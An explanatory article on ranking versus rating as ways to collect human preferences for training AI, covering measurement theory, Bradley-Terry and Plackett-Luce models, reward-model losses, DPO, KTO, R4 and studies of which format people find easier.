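# Ranking versus rating as ways to learn human preferences for AI training

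## What are ranking and rating, and why does AI training ask people for them?

Ranking and rating are two ways of collecting people's judgments. A ranking puts two or more options in order from best to worst. A rating gives one option a score or a category on its own, such as 5 out of 7. Psychologists and survey researchers have used both for about a century. AI developers now use them to train language models, including the ones behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They call the people who give the judgments annotators. The format of the question matters because training pushes a model towards whatever the annotators' answers favour.

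### One prompt and three answers

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot what to do about a landlord who wants to keep the whole deposit because of a scuffed wall. The model produces three answers. Answer A explains that ordinary wear is usually the landlord's cost, and drafts a letter asking for an itemised bill. Answer B gives the same explanation without the letter. Answer C suggests posting the landlord's home address online. A developer could put these to an annotator in several ways:

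| Format | Question | One annotator's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Which is better, A or B? | A |
| Full ordering | What is the order from best to worst? | A, B, C |
| Score from 1 to 7 | How good is each answer? | A 6, B 5, C 1 |
| Good or bad | Is each answer acceptable? | A good, B good, C bad |

The comparison and the full ordering are rankings; the score and the good-or-bad verdict are ratings.

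The full ordering contains three pairwise comparisons: A over B, A over C, and B over C. If the developer asks only for the best of the three outputs, the answer gives the first two comparisons but not the third. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) criticises early projects for asking only for the best output, since annotators may disagree about which one is best and the method ignores the other outputs.

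The scores contain the order too, and they seem to add that C is far worse than B while B is only a little worse than A. They can also show how good the answers are overall, which an ordering can't. A ranking of three awful answers would look exactly like a ranking of three excellent ones, but scores of 2, 1 and 1 would show that the answers were awful. But a rating can also contain less information than a ranking. The good-or-bad verdict records A and B as a tie, even though the annotator prefers A.

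### Why training needs people at all

In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. A game like Tetris has a score that can serve as the reward, but advice to a tenant has no built-in score. If a developer rewarded length, legal vocabulary or politeness instead, the program would probably learn to write long, legalistic or polite answers that don't help the tenant.

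Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) make the same point in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* about a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A formula for success would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to write one. A simple, approximate formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. People could instead show the robot what to do, but they can recognise many behaviours that they can't demonstrate. For example, it is hard to steer a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape through a backflip, but most people can tell whether it has done one.

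So developers ask people. Asking them about everything would cost far too much, since these systems may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, so developers usually train a reward model to stand in for the annotators. The model being trained produces outputs, and annotators rank or rate a sample of them. The developers fit the reward model to those judgments so that it can predict a score for any output. Further training then adjusts the original model so that its outputs earn higher predicted scores. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

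The judging has to continue during training, though. When the same researchers gathered all the judgments early on, in a test that used simulated ones, the reward model captured only part of the goal. Their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played the same volley over and over.

### Order and distance

Ordinal information is only about order, such as A ranking above B and B above C. Cardinal information is about how large the differences are. For example, the drop from B to C might be four times the drop from A to B. Strength of preference, meaning how much better a person finds one option than another, is cardinal.

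Whether a score from 1 to 7 is cardinal depends on how people use the seven steps, not on its being a number. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how one can change the numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, any relabelling that preserves the order is as good as the original. An "interval" scale, which carries what economists usually call cardinal information, must also keep equal differences equal. The only permitted change is therefore from *x* to *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, as when Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit. Building such a scale requires a way to establish that two intervals are equal. For thermometers, this is done by noting equal volumes of expansion, but a row of seven buttons on an annotator's screen comes with no comparable method.

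This can change which answer wins. Suppose three annotators give answer A scores of 2, 5 and 7, and answer B scores of 4, 4 and 5. The means are 4.67 and 4.33, so A wins. Now suppose the button numbers don't match the distances the annotators have in mind, and the 7 should be a 6 and the 2 should be a 1, while 4 and 5 are correct. A's mean falls to 4 and B wins, even though the annotators' opinions and the order of the buttons haven't changed. The median, or middle score, is 5 for A and 4 for B with both sets of numbers. This is why Stevens considered medians, but not means, proper for ordinal scales.

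Stevens considered it improper to average ordinal scores, but he did not want to ban the practice. Most of the scales that psychologists used were ordinal, and averaging them often led to useful results. The averages go wrong to the extent that the steps between scores are unequal. The same attitude seems right for annotators' scores. Someone who gives B a 5 and C a 1 very likely thinks the gap is large, but developers have to find out how large it is and whether it matches another annotator's four-step gap. Whether the gaps match depends on calibration, the extent to which the same number means the same thing across annotators and over time.

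### How comparisons came to yield distances

Comparisons can carry more information than they appear to, while scores may carry less. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone showed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* how to estimate how far apart items are using only judgments of which one is better, provided that people are a little inconsistent.

An observer who compares the same two handwriting samples on many occasions will not always choose the same one. Thurstone's explanation was that the apparent quality of each sample fluctuates around a typical value, so that the better sample sometimes looks worse. The closer the two typical values, the more often this happens, and so the share of wins gives a distance. In the simplest version of the law, every sample fluctuates equally and independently, and

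S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x₁₂

Here S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two samples on the scale, and x₁₂ is the point on the normal curve, in standard deviations, that corresponds to the share of judgments in favour of sample 1. The unit of the scale is the standard deviation of a single sample's fluctuation. The samples are about one unit apart if sample 1 wins 76% of the time, and about two units apart if it wins 92% of the time. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called the unit "frankly subjective" but stressed that the law allows checks of internal consistency. For example, if B beats A 76% of the time and C beats B 76% of the time, then C should beat A about 92% of the time if the model is right.

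The method has conditions, and they still matter for AI training:

- People have to waver. If A wins every time, the gap could be any large number. Thurstone noted that a share of 99% and a share of 55% are not equally reliable evidence about distance, and gave them different weights.
- The fluctuations have to be of similar size, or the analyst has to estimate them. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* works through a case where B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time, although one gap is only two thirds of the other. The larger gap simply goes with larger fluctuations.
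- A group has to behave like one wavering person. Thurstone thought this a safe assumption unless the group is "split in some curious way with prejudices". If 60% of annotators prefer A, that may mean that A is slightly better in everyone's eyes. It may also mean that two camps disagree strongly, and the percentage alone cannot tell a developer which.

Rating scales developed differently. In 1929 Thurstone and Chave published a way of building attitude scales in which many judges sorted statements into piles that seemed equally far apart. Ferguson's *A Study of the Likert Technique of Attitude Scale Construction* describes how the psychologist Rensis Likert tried to shorten this work in 1932 by doing without the judges. Likert's respondents marked each statement on five steps from "strongly disapprove" to "strongly approve", and the researcher added up the marks over many statements. His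 method assumes the steps are equal, because it drops the sorting that had tied the numbers to perceived distances. An annotator who scores a chatbot's answer from 1 to 7 is using a descendant of Likert's format, though often with a single overall score instead of a sum over many items.

Comparisons got their modern formula in 1952, from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. (The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked out the same model for chess tournaments in the 1920s.) Each option *i* has a hidden score *s*ᵢ, and the probability that people choose *i* over *j* is

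P(i over j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of one gives 73%, and a difference of two gives 88%. With suitable scaling, these probabilities are almost identical to Thurstone's. Given enough overlapping comparisons, the model can also estimate the probability for two options that nobody has compared directly, which is useful when there are too many pairs to ask about. Adding ten to every score changes none of the probabilities, so the model can't show that all three answers to the tenant were awful.

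### Scoring an agent, or comparing its clips

Researchers used both formats in reinforcement learning well before they used it to train chatbots. *TAMER: Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2008) proposed using ratings to train programs. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) is the better-known account and includes experiments. In TAMER, a trainer watches the program act and presses one key to approve or another to disapprove. The program learns to predict the trainer's responses and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It learns nothing from moments when the trainer presses neither key, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

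Nine people trained Tetris players this way, and nineteen trained a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. By their third game, the Tetris players were clearing about 66 lines on average, while the other methods in Knox and Stone's comparison were clearing five lines or none at that stage. Human ratings sped up early learning, but some of the other methods eventually did much better, reaching hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

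Although TAMER's trainers gave ratings, the program needed to learn from them only which actions were better than others. Knox and Stone note that a learned model will lead to the same choices as the trainer's own standard if it puts every pair of actions in the right order, even if its numbers are wrong. They also suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the program improves, so that a move that earned approval in the first game earns less in the third. If they were right, this is a calibration problem that should affect comparisons less, because the trainer judges both options in a pair at the same moment, by the same standard.

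Christiano and colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, chose comparisons. Their annotators watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. The system counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the incomparable pairs. Each reply took three to five seconds on average. On simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as agents trained with the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward formula, from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

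The researchers' main reason for avoiding scores was that they found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores". They observed this in their own work but gave no measurement of how consistent people were in each format. They did test scores against comparisons, but with a simulated annotator that knew the true reward and never made mistakes. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from the exact scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the scores were hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than positive or negative, neither format won consistently. The test therefore gives a reason to prefer comparisons even when the scores are perfect, at least on some tasks, but it did not include scores given by people.

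The preference for comparisons still spread. Two years later, a survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), described preferences or rankings as more natural to ask of human trainers. That could mean that comparing takes less effort than scoring, which is easy to believe for two-second clips but less obvious for two long essays. It could also mean that comparisons are more reliable, in that people repeat them, and agree with one another, more often than they do with scores. Even if both are true, comparisons may not carry enough information, because an annotator who mildly prefers A and one who finds B dangerous press the same button. Some questions, unlike how good a backflip looks, can also be answered only by the person concerned, such as how much pain relief is worth a given risk, or how much of their savings they could bear to lose. It is harder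 to guess from experiments with robots and video games whether either format gets usable answers to questions like those.

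## How do rankings and ratings become a training signal?

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, replacing its last layer so that it outputs one score for a prompt and an answer. They then train it to reduce the loss, a number that is higher when the scores fit the annotators' judgments less well. Rankings and ratings need different losses because a ranking gives information only about the differences between scores, while a rating gives information about each score separately.

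### From a choice to a loss

If s(A) and s(B) are the hidden scores of two answers, dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley-Terry formula by exp(s(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))) = σ(s(A) − s(B))

where σ, the logistic function, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, shows how to get from here to a loss. The best scores are the ones that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is a long product, so developers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and put a minus sign in front so that smaller is better. Each comparison then contributes

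loss = −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser))

Suppose the reward model currently gives the three answers to the tenant scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C.

| Pair | Difference in scores | Probability | Loss if the annotator agrees | Loss if the annotator disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| B over C | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| A over C | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

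Training changes the scores most where the prediction was most wrong. Each update is proportional to the probability the model gave to the option the annotator didn't pick. If A's score is one point above B's, the model gives A a 73% chance of being picked, so the update is proportional to 0.27 if the annotator picks A and 0.73 if the annotator picks B. If 73% of annotators prefer A, the updates cancel out on average when the scores are one point apart. If everyone prefers A, they never cancel out, and more training always moves the scores further apart. Thurstone's method had the same problem with people whose judgments never varied. Developers usually go through the comparisons only once, mainly to avoid overfitting, and this also limits how far apart the scores move.

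The size of the unit for scores is a convention. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of a broader model of uncertain quality, partly by assuming that the logistic distribution has a scale of exactly one. Whether the gaps between scores reflect how much people care is a separate question.

### Rankings of more than two answers

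The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea to longer rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With the same scores,

P(A, then B, then C) = e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁻¹) × e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.705 × 0.881 ≈ 0.62

The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the ranking, and here it is about 0.48. With only two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Starling, an early family of open chatbots, used reward models trained with this ranking loss.

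Developers can also split a ranking into pairs and use the pairwise loss. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so three answers give 3 pairs, four give 6 and nine give 36. These pairs aren't independent. If an annotator ranks A over B and B over C, the pair A over C adds no information. Three independent choices could also produce a circular result, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most as much information as about 18 yes-or-no answers, half of what 36 independent comparisons could carry.

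To train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI had annotators rank between four and nine answers per prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). When the researchers shuffled all the pairs of answers into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each answer could appear in as many as eight separate updates. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. The reward model then predicted new comparisons much better, and training it took less compute because it had to process each answer only once. Averaging also stops a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

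### Ratings as numbers to predict

The simplest way to use a rating is to train the reward model to predict it. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, rescaled ratings from 1 to 7 so that they ran from 0 to 1, put the reward model's score through σ so that it fell in the same range, and used the squared error:

loss = (σ(s) − t)²

Here t is the rescaled rating. (The ratings they trained on came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, because they had too few from people.)

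Suppose an annotator rates answer C a little higher, giving the three answers 6, 5 and 2. Subtracting 1 from each rating and dividing by 6 gives targets of 0.83, 0.67 and 0.17. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding ten to every score.

| Answer | Rating | Target | Score | σ(score) | Loss | Loss after adding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.83 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
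| B | 5 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.004 | 0.11 |
| C | 2 | 0.17 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.010 | 0.69 |

The average loss rises from 0.006 to 0.28 because the model now predicts a near-perfect rating for all three answers, including the one that suggests posting the landlord's address. The pairwise loss doesn't change, since 12 − 11 is still 1.

This matters little for training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that two sets of scores that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same model after ideal reinforcement learning of the usual kind, because that training only has to shift probability between answers to the same prompt. OpenAI still adjusted the level of InstructGPT's scores before reinforcement learning, so that answers written by its annotators averaged zero. But a developer who wants to know whether the best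 of the three answers is good enough to send to the tenant does need the level.

The regression loss needs stronger assumptions to learn the level. It treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 5 to 6, which is the assumption that worried Stevens. It also sets the same target for every annotator's 5, so poor calibration distorts the scores.

### Ratings as ordered classes

Some methods avoid the first assumption by treating ratings as categories that have an order but no fixed spacing. White, Wu and colleagues did this in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where people rated short clips of simulated robots on scales such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Their reward model predicts a total reward for each clip. The method rescales these totals so that the lowest in the data is 0 and the highest is 1, then divides the range into classes.

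The method sets the boundaries according to how often the annotator used each rating. Suppose someone rated ten clips and called three bad, five neutral and two good. The method sorts the ten predicted totals from lowest to highest and puts one boundary halfway between the third and fourth, and the other halfway between the eighth and ninth. This accounts for some people rating clips "good" much more often than others do.

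If R is a clip's predicted total and class i runs from Bᵢ to Bᵢ₊₁, the probability of class i is proportional to

exp(−k (R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁))

where k sets how consistent the annotator is assumed to be. The product of the two brackets is negative only when R lies between the boundaries, so the class that contains R gets the highest probability. For example, with boundaries at 0.4 and 0.7 and k = 20, a clip with a total of 0.5 has a 75% chance of the rating "neutral", 18% of "bad" and 7% of "good". The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the annotator's actual rating.

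*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) criticises this loss for ignoring the order of the classes, since a rating of 3 should count as closer to 4 than to 1. That criticism is fair for ordinary classifiers but seems wrong for this formula, which places the classes in order along one scale. In the example, if the annotator called a clip "good", a predicted total of 0.5 gives a loss of 2.7, while a total of 0.1, which is further from the "good" range, gives a loss of 11.4.

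In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) object to how training treats clips within the same class. White and colleagues wrote that a class is most probable when the clip's total reward is at the midpoint of the class. If so, training pushes the totals of all clips with the same rating towards that midpoint. Now suppose that the annotator's true reward puts every "neutral" clip slightly above the midpoint. The true reward sorts all the clips correctly, but it doesn't have the lowest possible loss, so training would exclude it in favour of a reward that puts the clips at the midpoint.

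The midpoint claim is only roughly right. The R² terms cancel in the probabilities, so the probability of the top class keeps rising up to the top of the range. In the example, "good" has a probability of 86% at its midpoint of 0.85 and 97% at 1. But the objection still holds, because the loss is lower at particular positions within a class, and the ratings contain no evidence for those positions.

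Kharyal and colleagues' own method, R4 (short for Ranked Return Regression for RL), uses only the order of the classes:

1. It takes one clip from each rating class and predicts a total reward for each.
2. It ranks the clips by predicted total, with 0 for the lowest.
3. It compares each clip's rank with its rating class, and the loss is the average squared difference.

If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. The usual training methods don't work with ordinary ranks, because a small change in a score usually leaves every rank the same and so doesn't show which way to adjust the score. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks, which change smoothly with the scores. For example, scores of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have ordinary ranks of 1, 0 and 2, but might have soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5. With less smoothing, the soft ranks come very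 close to the ordinary ones.

With exact ranks, any scores that put the tenant's three answers in the order A, B, C have zero loss under R4, whether they are 2, 1 and −1 or 12, 11 and 9. Kharyal and colleagues prove more generally that if the ratings contain no mistakes and the reward model can represent the true reward, the rewards with the lowest loss are exactly those that place every clip above all the clips with lower ratings. The true reward is always one of them. If the ratings do contain mistakes, training should still recover the right order, as long as the mistakes don't give worse clips higher ratings on average.

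R4 collects ratings but learns from them much as it would from rankings. It can get many more comparisons from each judgment than pairwise ranking does. If someone rates 100 clips and puts 20 in each of five classes, the ratings imply 4,000 ordered pairs, while 100 pairwise comparisons give 100. But all 4,000 depend on the annotator having kept roughly the same standard throughout.

### How well R4 trains agents

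Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 on six simulated movement tasks against White and colleagues' method and three methods that learn from comparisons (PEBBLE, SURF and QPA). A program that knew the true reward gave the ratings and comparisons. The table shows the average final reward, where higher is better.

| Task | R4 | White and colleagues | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 627 (QPA) |
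| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 293 (SURF) |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 502 (QPA) |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 501 | 438 | 142 (SURF) |
| Four-legged robot, running | 451 | 467 | 215 (PEBBLE) |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 (PEBBLE) |

R4 came first in five of the six tasks, and Kharyal and colleagues report that its lead over all four rivals was statistically significant in four. Many of the gaps are large, but the statistics deserve some caution. With only five runs per method, averages of 737 and 627 with standard deviations of 173 and 199 would not normally give the reported p-value of 0.005. The test probably treated several measurements from each run as independent. The paper also claims that R4 learned significantly faster than every rival in three tasks, but the results in its tables meet its own threshold for significance only for the humanoid.

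The comparison methods had one advantage, because the budget counted a comparison of two clips the same as a rating of one. R4 had its own schedule for requesting feedback and its own way of choosing clips. These probably don't explain most of R4's lead, since R4 did about as well without them in two of the three tasks where the researchers checked, and the rivals did no better with R4's schedule.

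In a cleaner test of the loss itself, R4 and the older method from White and colleagues learned from the same fixed set of simulated ratings. R4 earned an average of 3,638 against 1,746 on a running task, 9,212 against 8,486 on balancing a double pendulum, and −20 against −39 on reaching for a target. The paper's text gives p-values below 0.03 for all three tasks, but the lowest in its table for the reaching task is 0.040. R4 was also much less sensitive to rating errors. On the pendulum task, it did about as well with 80% of the ratings off by one class as the older method did with 10% off.

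Eight people then provided real ratings, 100 for each task they took part in. They used from 4 to 12 classes, and some put only one clip in a class. R4 again did better than the older method, with average rewards of −28 against −45 on reaching and 1,410 against 724 on hopping. This shows that R4 makes better use of people's ratings, but nobody in the study gave comparisons, so the results don't show whether ratings from people train agents better than rankings.

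White and colleagues did make that comparison, having twenty people each spend 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing them. On the two tasks with a measurable reward, agents trained on the ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better, but only seven people worked on each task. Together, the two papers suggest that the choice of loss can matter at least as much as the format. On the walking task, ratings led to either the best result in the table or a very poor one, depending on the method used to learn from them.

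### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the usual goal of reinforcement learning on human feedback, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the original model. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the original model was equally likely to produce A, B or C, and β is 1, rewards of 2, 1 and −1 lead to probabilities of about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%.

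DPO uses this relationship in reverse. The change in an answer's probability reveals the reward it must have had, apart from a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt:

reward = β log(new probability / original probability) + constant

In the example, A's probability has risen from 33.3% to 70.5% and B's has fallen from 33.3% to 26%. The logarithms of the two ratios are 0.75 and −0.25, and they differ by 1, just as the original scores did. The pairwise loss needs only this difference, so the constant cancels, and developers can put the probabilities straight into the loss:

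loss = −log σ(β log(ratio for the winner) − β log(ratio for the loser))

Training on this loss makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, and the changes are largest where the model ranks the two in the wrong order. DPO still relies on Bradley-Terry, though Rafailov and colleagues also give a Plackett-Luce version for longer rankings. In their 2023 tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue.

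Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, found a way to do something similar with good-or-bad labels. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO takes r, the logarithm of the new probability over the original one, and compares it with a reference point z, which represents how far the model has moved on average. In the notation of *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), slightly simplified, the losses are

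good answer: λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z)))

bad answer: λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z − r)))

The loss falls as good answers become more likely than the reference point and bad ones become less likely. The weights λ_D and λ_U let developers make up for having many more labels of one kind. Each label applies to one answer, so a developer can use a single thumbs-down from a user without finding a second answer for comparison.

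DPO makes its largest adjustments when a judgment strongly contradicts the model. But in KTO, a label that strongly contradicts the model has little effect, because KTO's curve is flat at both ends. This helps if the label is a mistake, but hurts if the label is correct and the model is badly wrong.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. For the main test, they split each existing comparison into two labels, "good" for the winner and "bad" for the loser. This crude conversion loses information. It would label the tenant's answer B as bad for losing to A, even though an annotator asked directly would call both good. KTO's success despite this loss is surprising, and the researchers also report that it did not depend on the labels having come from comparisons. KTO could match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples.

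### What happens to ties

The basic Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties, because the probabilities that A wins and that B wins add up to one. Counting a tie as half a win for each side, as Christiano and colleagues did, pulls the two scores closer together. Bansal and colleagues dropped ties from their pairwise training, which is a common practice. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar quality before using DPO.

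Chen and colleagues tried a formula that the statisticians Rao and Kupper published in 1967. It assumes that judges can't detect differences below some threshold α:

P(A wins) = σ(s(A) − s(B) − α)

The probability that B wins has the same form with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. Chen and colleagues set α to about 1.1, so that equally good answers tie half the time. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A wins 47.5% of the time, B wins 11%, and they tie 41.5%. A and C, whose scores are three apart, tie only 11% of the time. A tie is therefore evidence that two scores are close, and training on it brings them closer.

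In translation and summarisation experiments, adding near-ties to ordinary DPO as if they were wins made the results worse. Using the Rao-Kupper formula, or a similar one by Davidson, avoided this harm and also kept the models closer to the original. However, the near-ties came from automatic scores, not from people who had said that two answers were equally good.

Thresholds also work for comparisons with more than three possible answers. The HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets record preferences on seven levels, from −3 for "significantly worse" to +3 for "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proposes learning the thresholds between levels together with the scores, so that the data determine how large a gap "significantly better" implies. An older approach, which Meta used for Llama 2, subtracts a fixed margin from the difference between the scores. For example, A's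 rating of 6 and C's rating of 2 give a margin of 4. If their scores differ by 3, this margin raises the loss from 0.05 to 1.31, so training pushes the scores much further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as Meta scaled up.

Equal ratings need no special formula, but their effect depends on the loss. Regression moves the scores of two answers rated 5 towards the same number. White and colleagues' method likewise isn't trained to separate clips in the same class, and they acknowledge that it may learn a less refined reward than comparisons would. R4 takes only one clip from each class at a time, so it never compares two clips with the same rating. It can therefore give them quite different scores, but only ratings of other clips can help determine which should be higher. KTO makes two "good" answers more likely without learning which is better. If an annotator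 prefers A to B but gives both the same label, none of these methods can recover that preference from those labels alone.

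## Which is easier for people to answer?

Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare clips more easily than score them, but White and colleagues had people try both formats and reported that rating was less demanding. The findings differ partly because researchers measure ease in different ways. A comparison covers two items with one answer, so it can take longer than a rating and still cover more items per minute. "Easier" can also mean fewer mistakes, less mental effort, or a format that people would choose to use again, and a format that does better on one of these measures may do worse on another.

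### Seven tasks, compared or scored

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The 100 workers on each task were paid 20 cents each and randomly assigned to compare or score. In one task, scorers estimated the age of each person in ten photographs, while comparers saw the photographs in pairs and picked the older person. In the others, workers judged how much of a box a circle fills, the distance between American cities, the number of misspelled words in a paragraph, the frequency of a piano note, the quality of advertising taglines, and the relevance of images to the search term "Internet".

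To measure both formats the same way, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items a worker had scored higher. A tie counted as half an error, the average error from guessing at random. The tagline and search-result tasks have no correct answers, so their "error" is how often workers disagreed with one another.

In the 2014 results, comparing had a lower error than scoring in all seven tasks. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) contains a revised table for the same tasks. In it, the largest gap, on distances between cities, almost disappeared, and scoring had the lower error for taglines. Each cell below lists the figure for comparing first, then the figure for scoring.

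| Task | Items | Error, 2014 | Error, 2015 | Median total time, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 25 | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 10 | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 16 | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 8 | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
| Piano notes | 10 | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
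| Taglines | 10 | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
| Search results | 20 | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |

(The 2014 times were the same except for 144 seconds for comparing spelling and 305 seconds for scoring distances.)

In the revised figures, comparing did better than rating on six of the seven tasks. The gap is wide for circles and piano notes. For the other tasks it is two to four points, which could easily be chance with about 50 people in each version. The tagline and search result tasks are the most like judging a chatbot's answers, because people had to give an opinion. Comparing did slightly worse on one of these and slightly better on the other.

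It is still surprising that comparing did better, because scores already contain an order. Shah and colleagues suggest that comparing is a different mental process from scoring, with its own, often smaller, errors. If people instead compared two circles by estimating each area and checking which number was larger, sorting a worker's scores would be at least as informative as asking for the order directly.

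Comparers also finished sooner in every task, taking between 44% and 73% of the scorers' time. The researchers don't give the number of pairs each worker saw, so this doesn't show that one comparison is quicker than one score. If each item appeared in only one pair, comparers gave half as many answers as scorers, and the time per answer was similar on most tasks. A comparison would have taken about 6 seconds and a score 7 for photographs, 13 seconds each for piano notes, and 10.5 and 9 seconds for distances. For taglines, a comparison would have taken 50 seconds and a score 34.

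But some items may have appeared more than once. To put items on a common scale, researchers need comparisons that link them all, directly or through other items. They had such links for spelling, distances and piano notes, but not for ages. If every worker saw the same pairs, each worker needed at least 15 comparisons to link the 16 distances, so each comparison took less than 6 seconds. If workers saw different pairs, the earlier estimate could still be right.

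A comparison carries less information than a score, so comparisons may not be more efficient even when people make them faster. If developers spread *n* scores evenly over *d* items, and the scores have random errors with a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared error for each item is σ²*d*/*n*. Shah and colleagues proved that the error from comparisons shrinks in the same way, multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise. The better format therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, and collecting more answers doesn't change which format is better. In 2014, they recommended first trying both formats on a few items with known answers.

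They also combined the answers of five workers at a time. Comparisons gave better estimates of piano notes (an average squared error of 0.44 against 0.51) and distances (0.17 against 0.33), while scores were only slightly better for spelling (0.35 against 0.36). The result for distances is doubtful. The combined scores had a rank correlation of only 0.085 with the truth, which implies they put about 46% of pairs in the wrong order. That matches the original error rate for distances but not the revised rate of 20%, and combining five people's scores shouldn't make the ordering so much worse.

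### Good or bad, or better or worse

In a study by White and colleagues, 20 people used both formats, in random order, to train a simulated cheetah, swimmer or one-legged robot. After each format, they answered questions about mental demand, success, effort and frustration. At the end, they compared the two formats directly.

Participants generally found comparing more demanding and more discouraging than rating, and felt they did better when rating. Yet they liked the two formats equally. One person preferred comparing because it was more of a challenge.

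The ratings in this study were only "good" or "bad", which is about as simple as a rating can be. Much of the usual case against scores is about using numbers. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, point out how strange it would be to say "I like this film 0.4 much". Calling something "good" avoids that problem. The results from White's participants are therefore decent evidence that judging one short clip is easier than choosing between two, but weak evidence about scales from 1 to 7.

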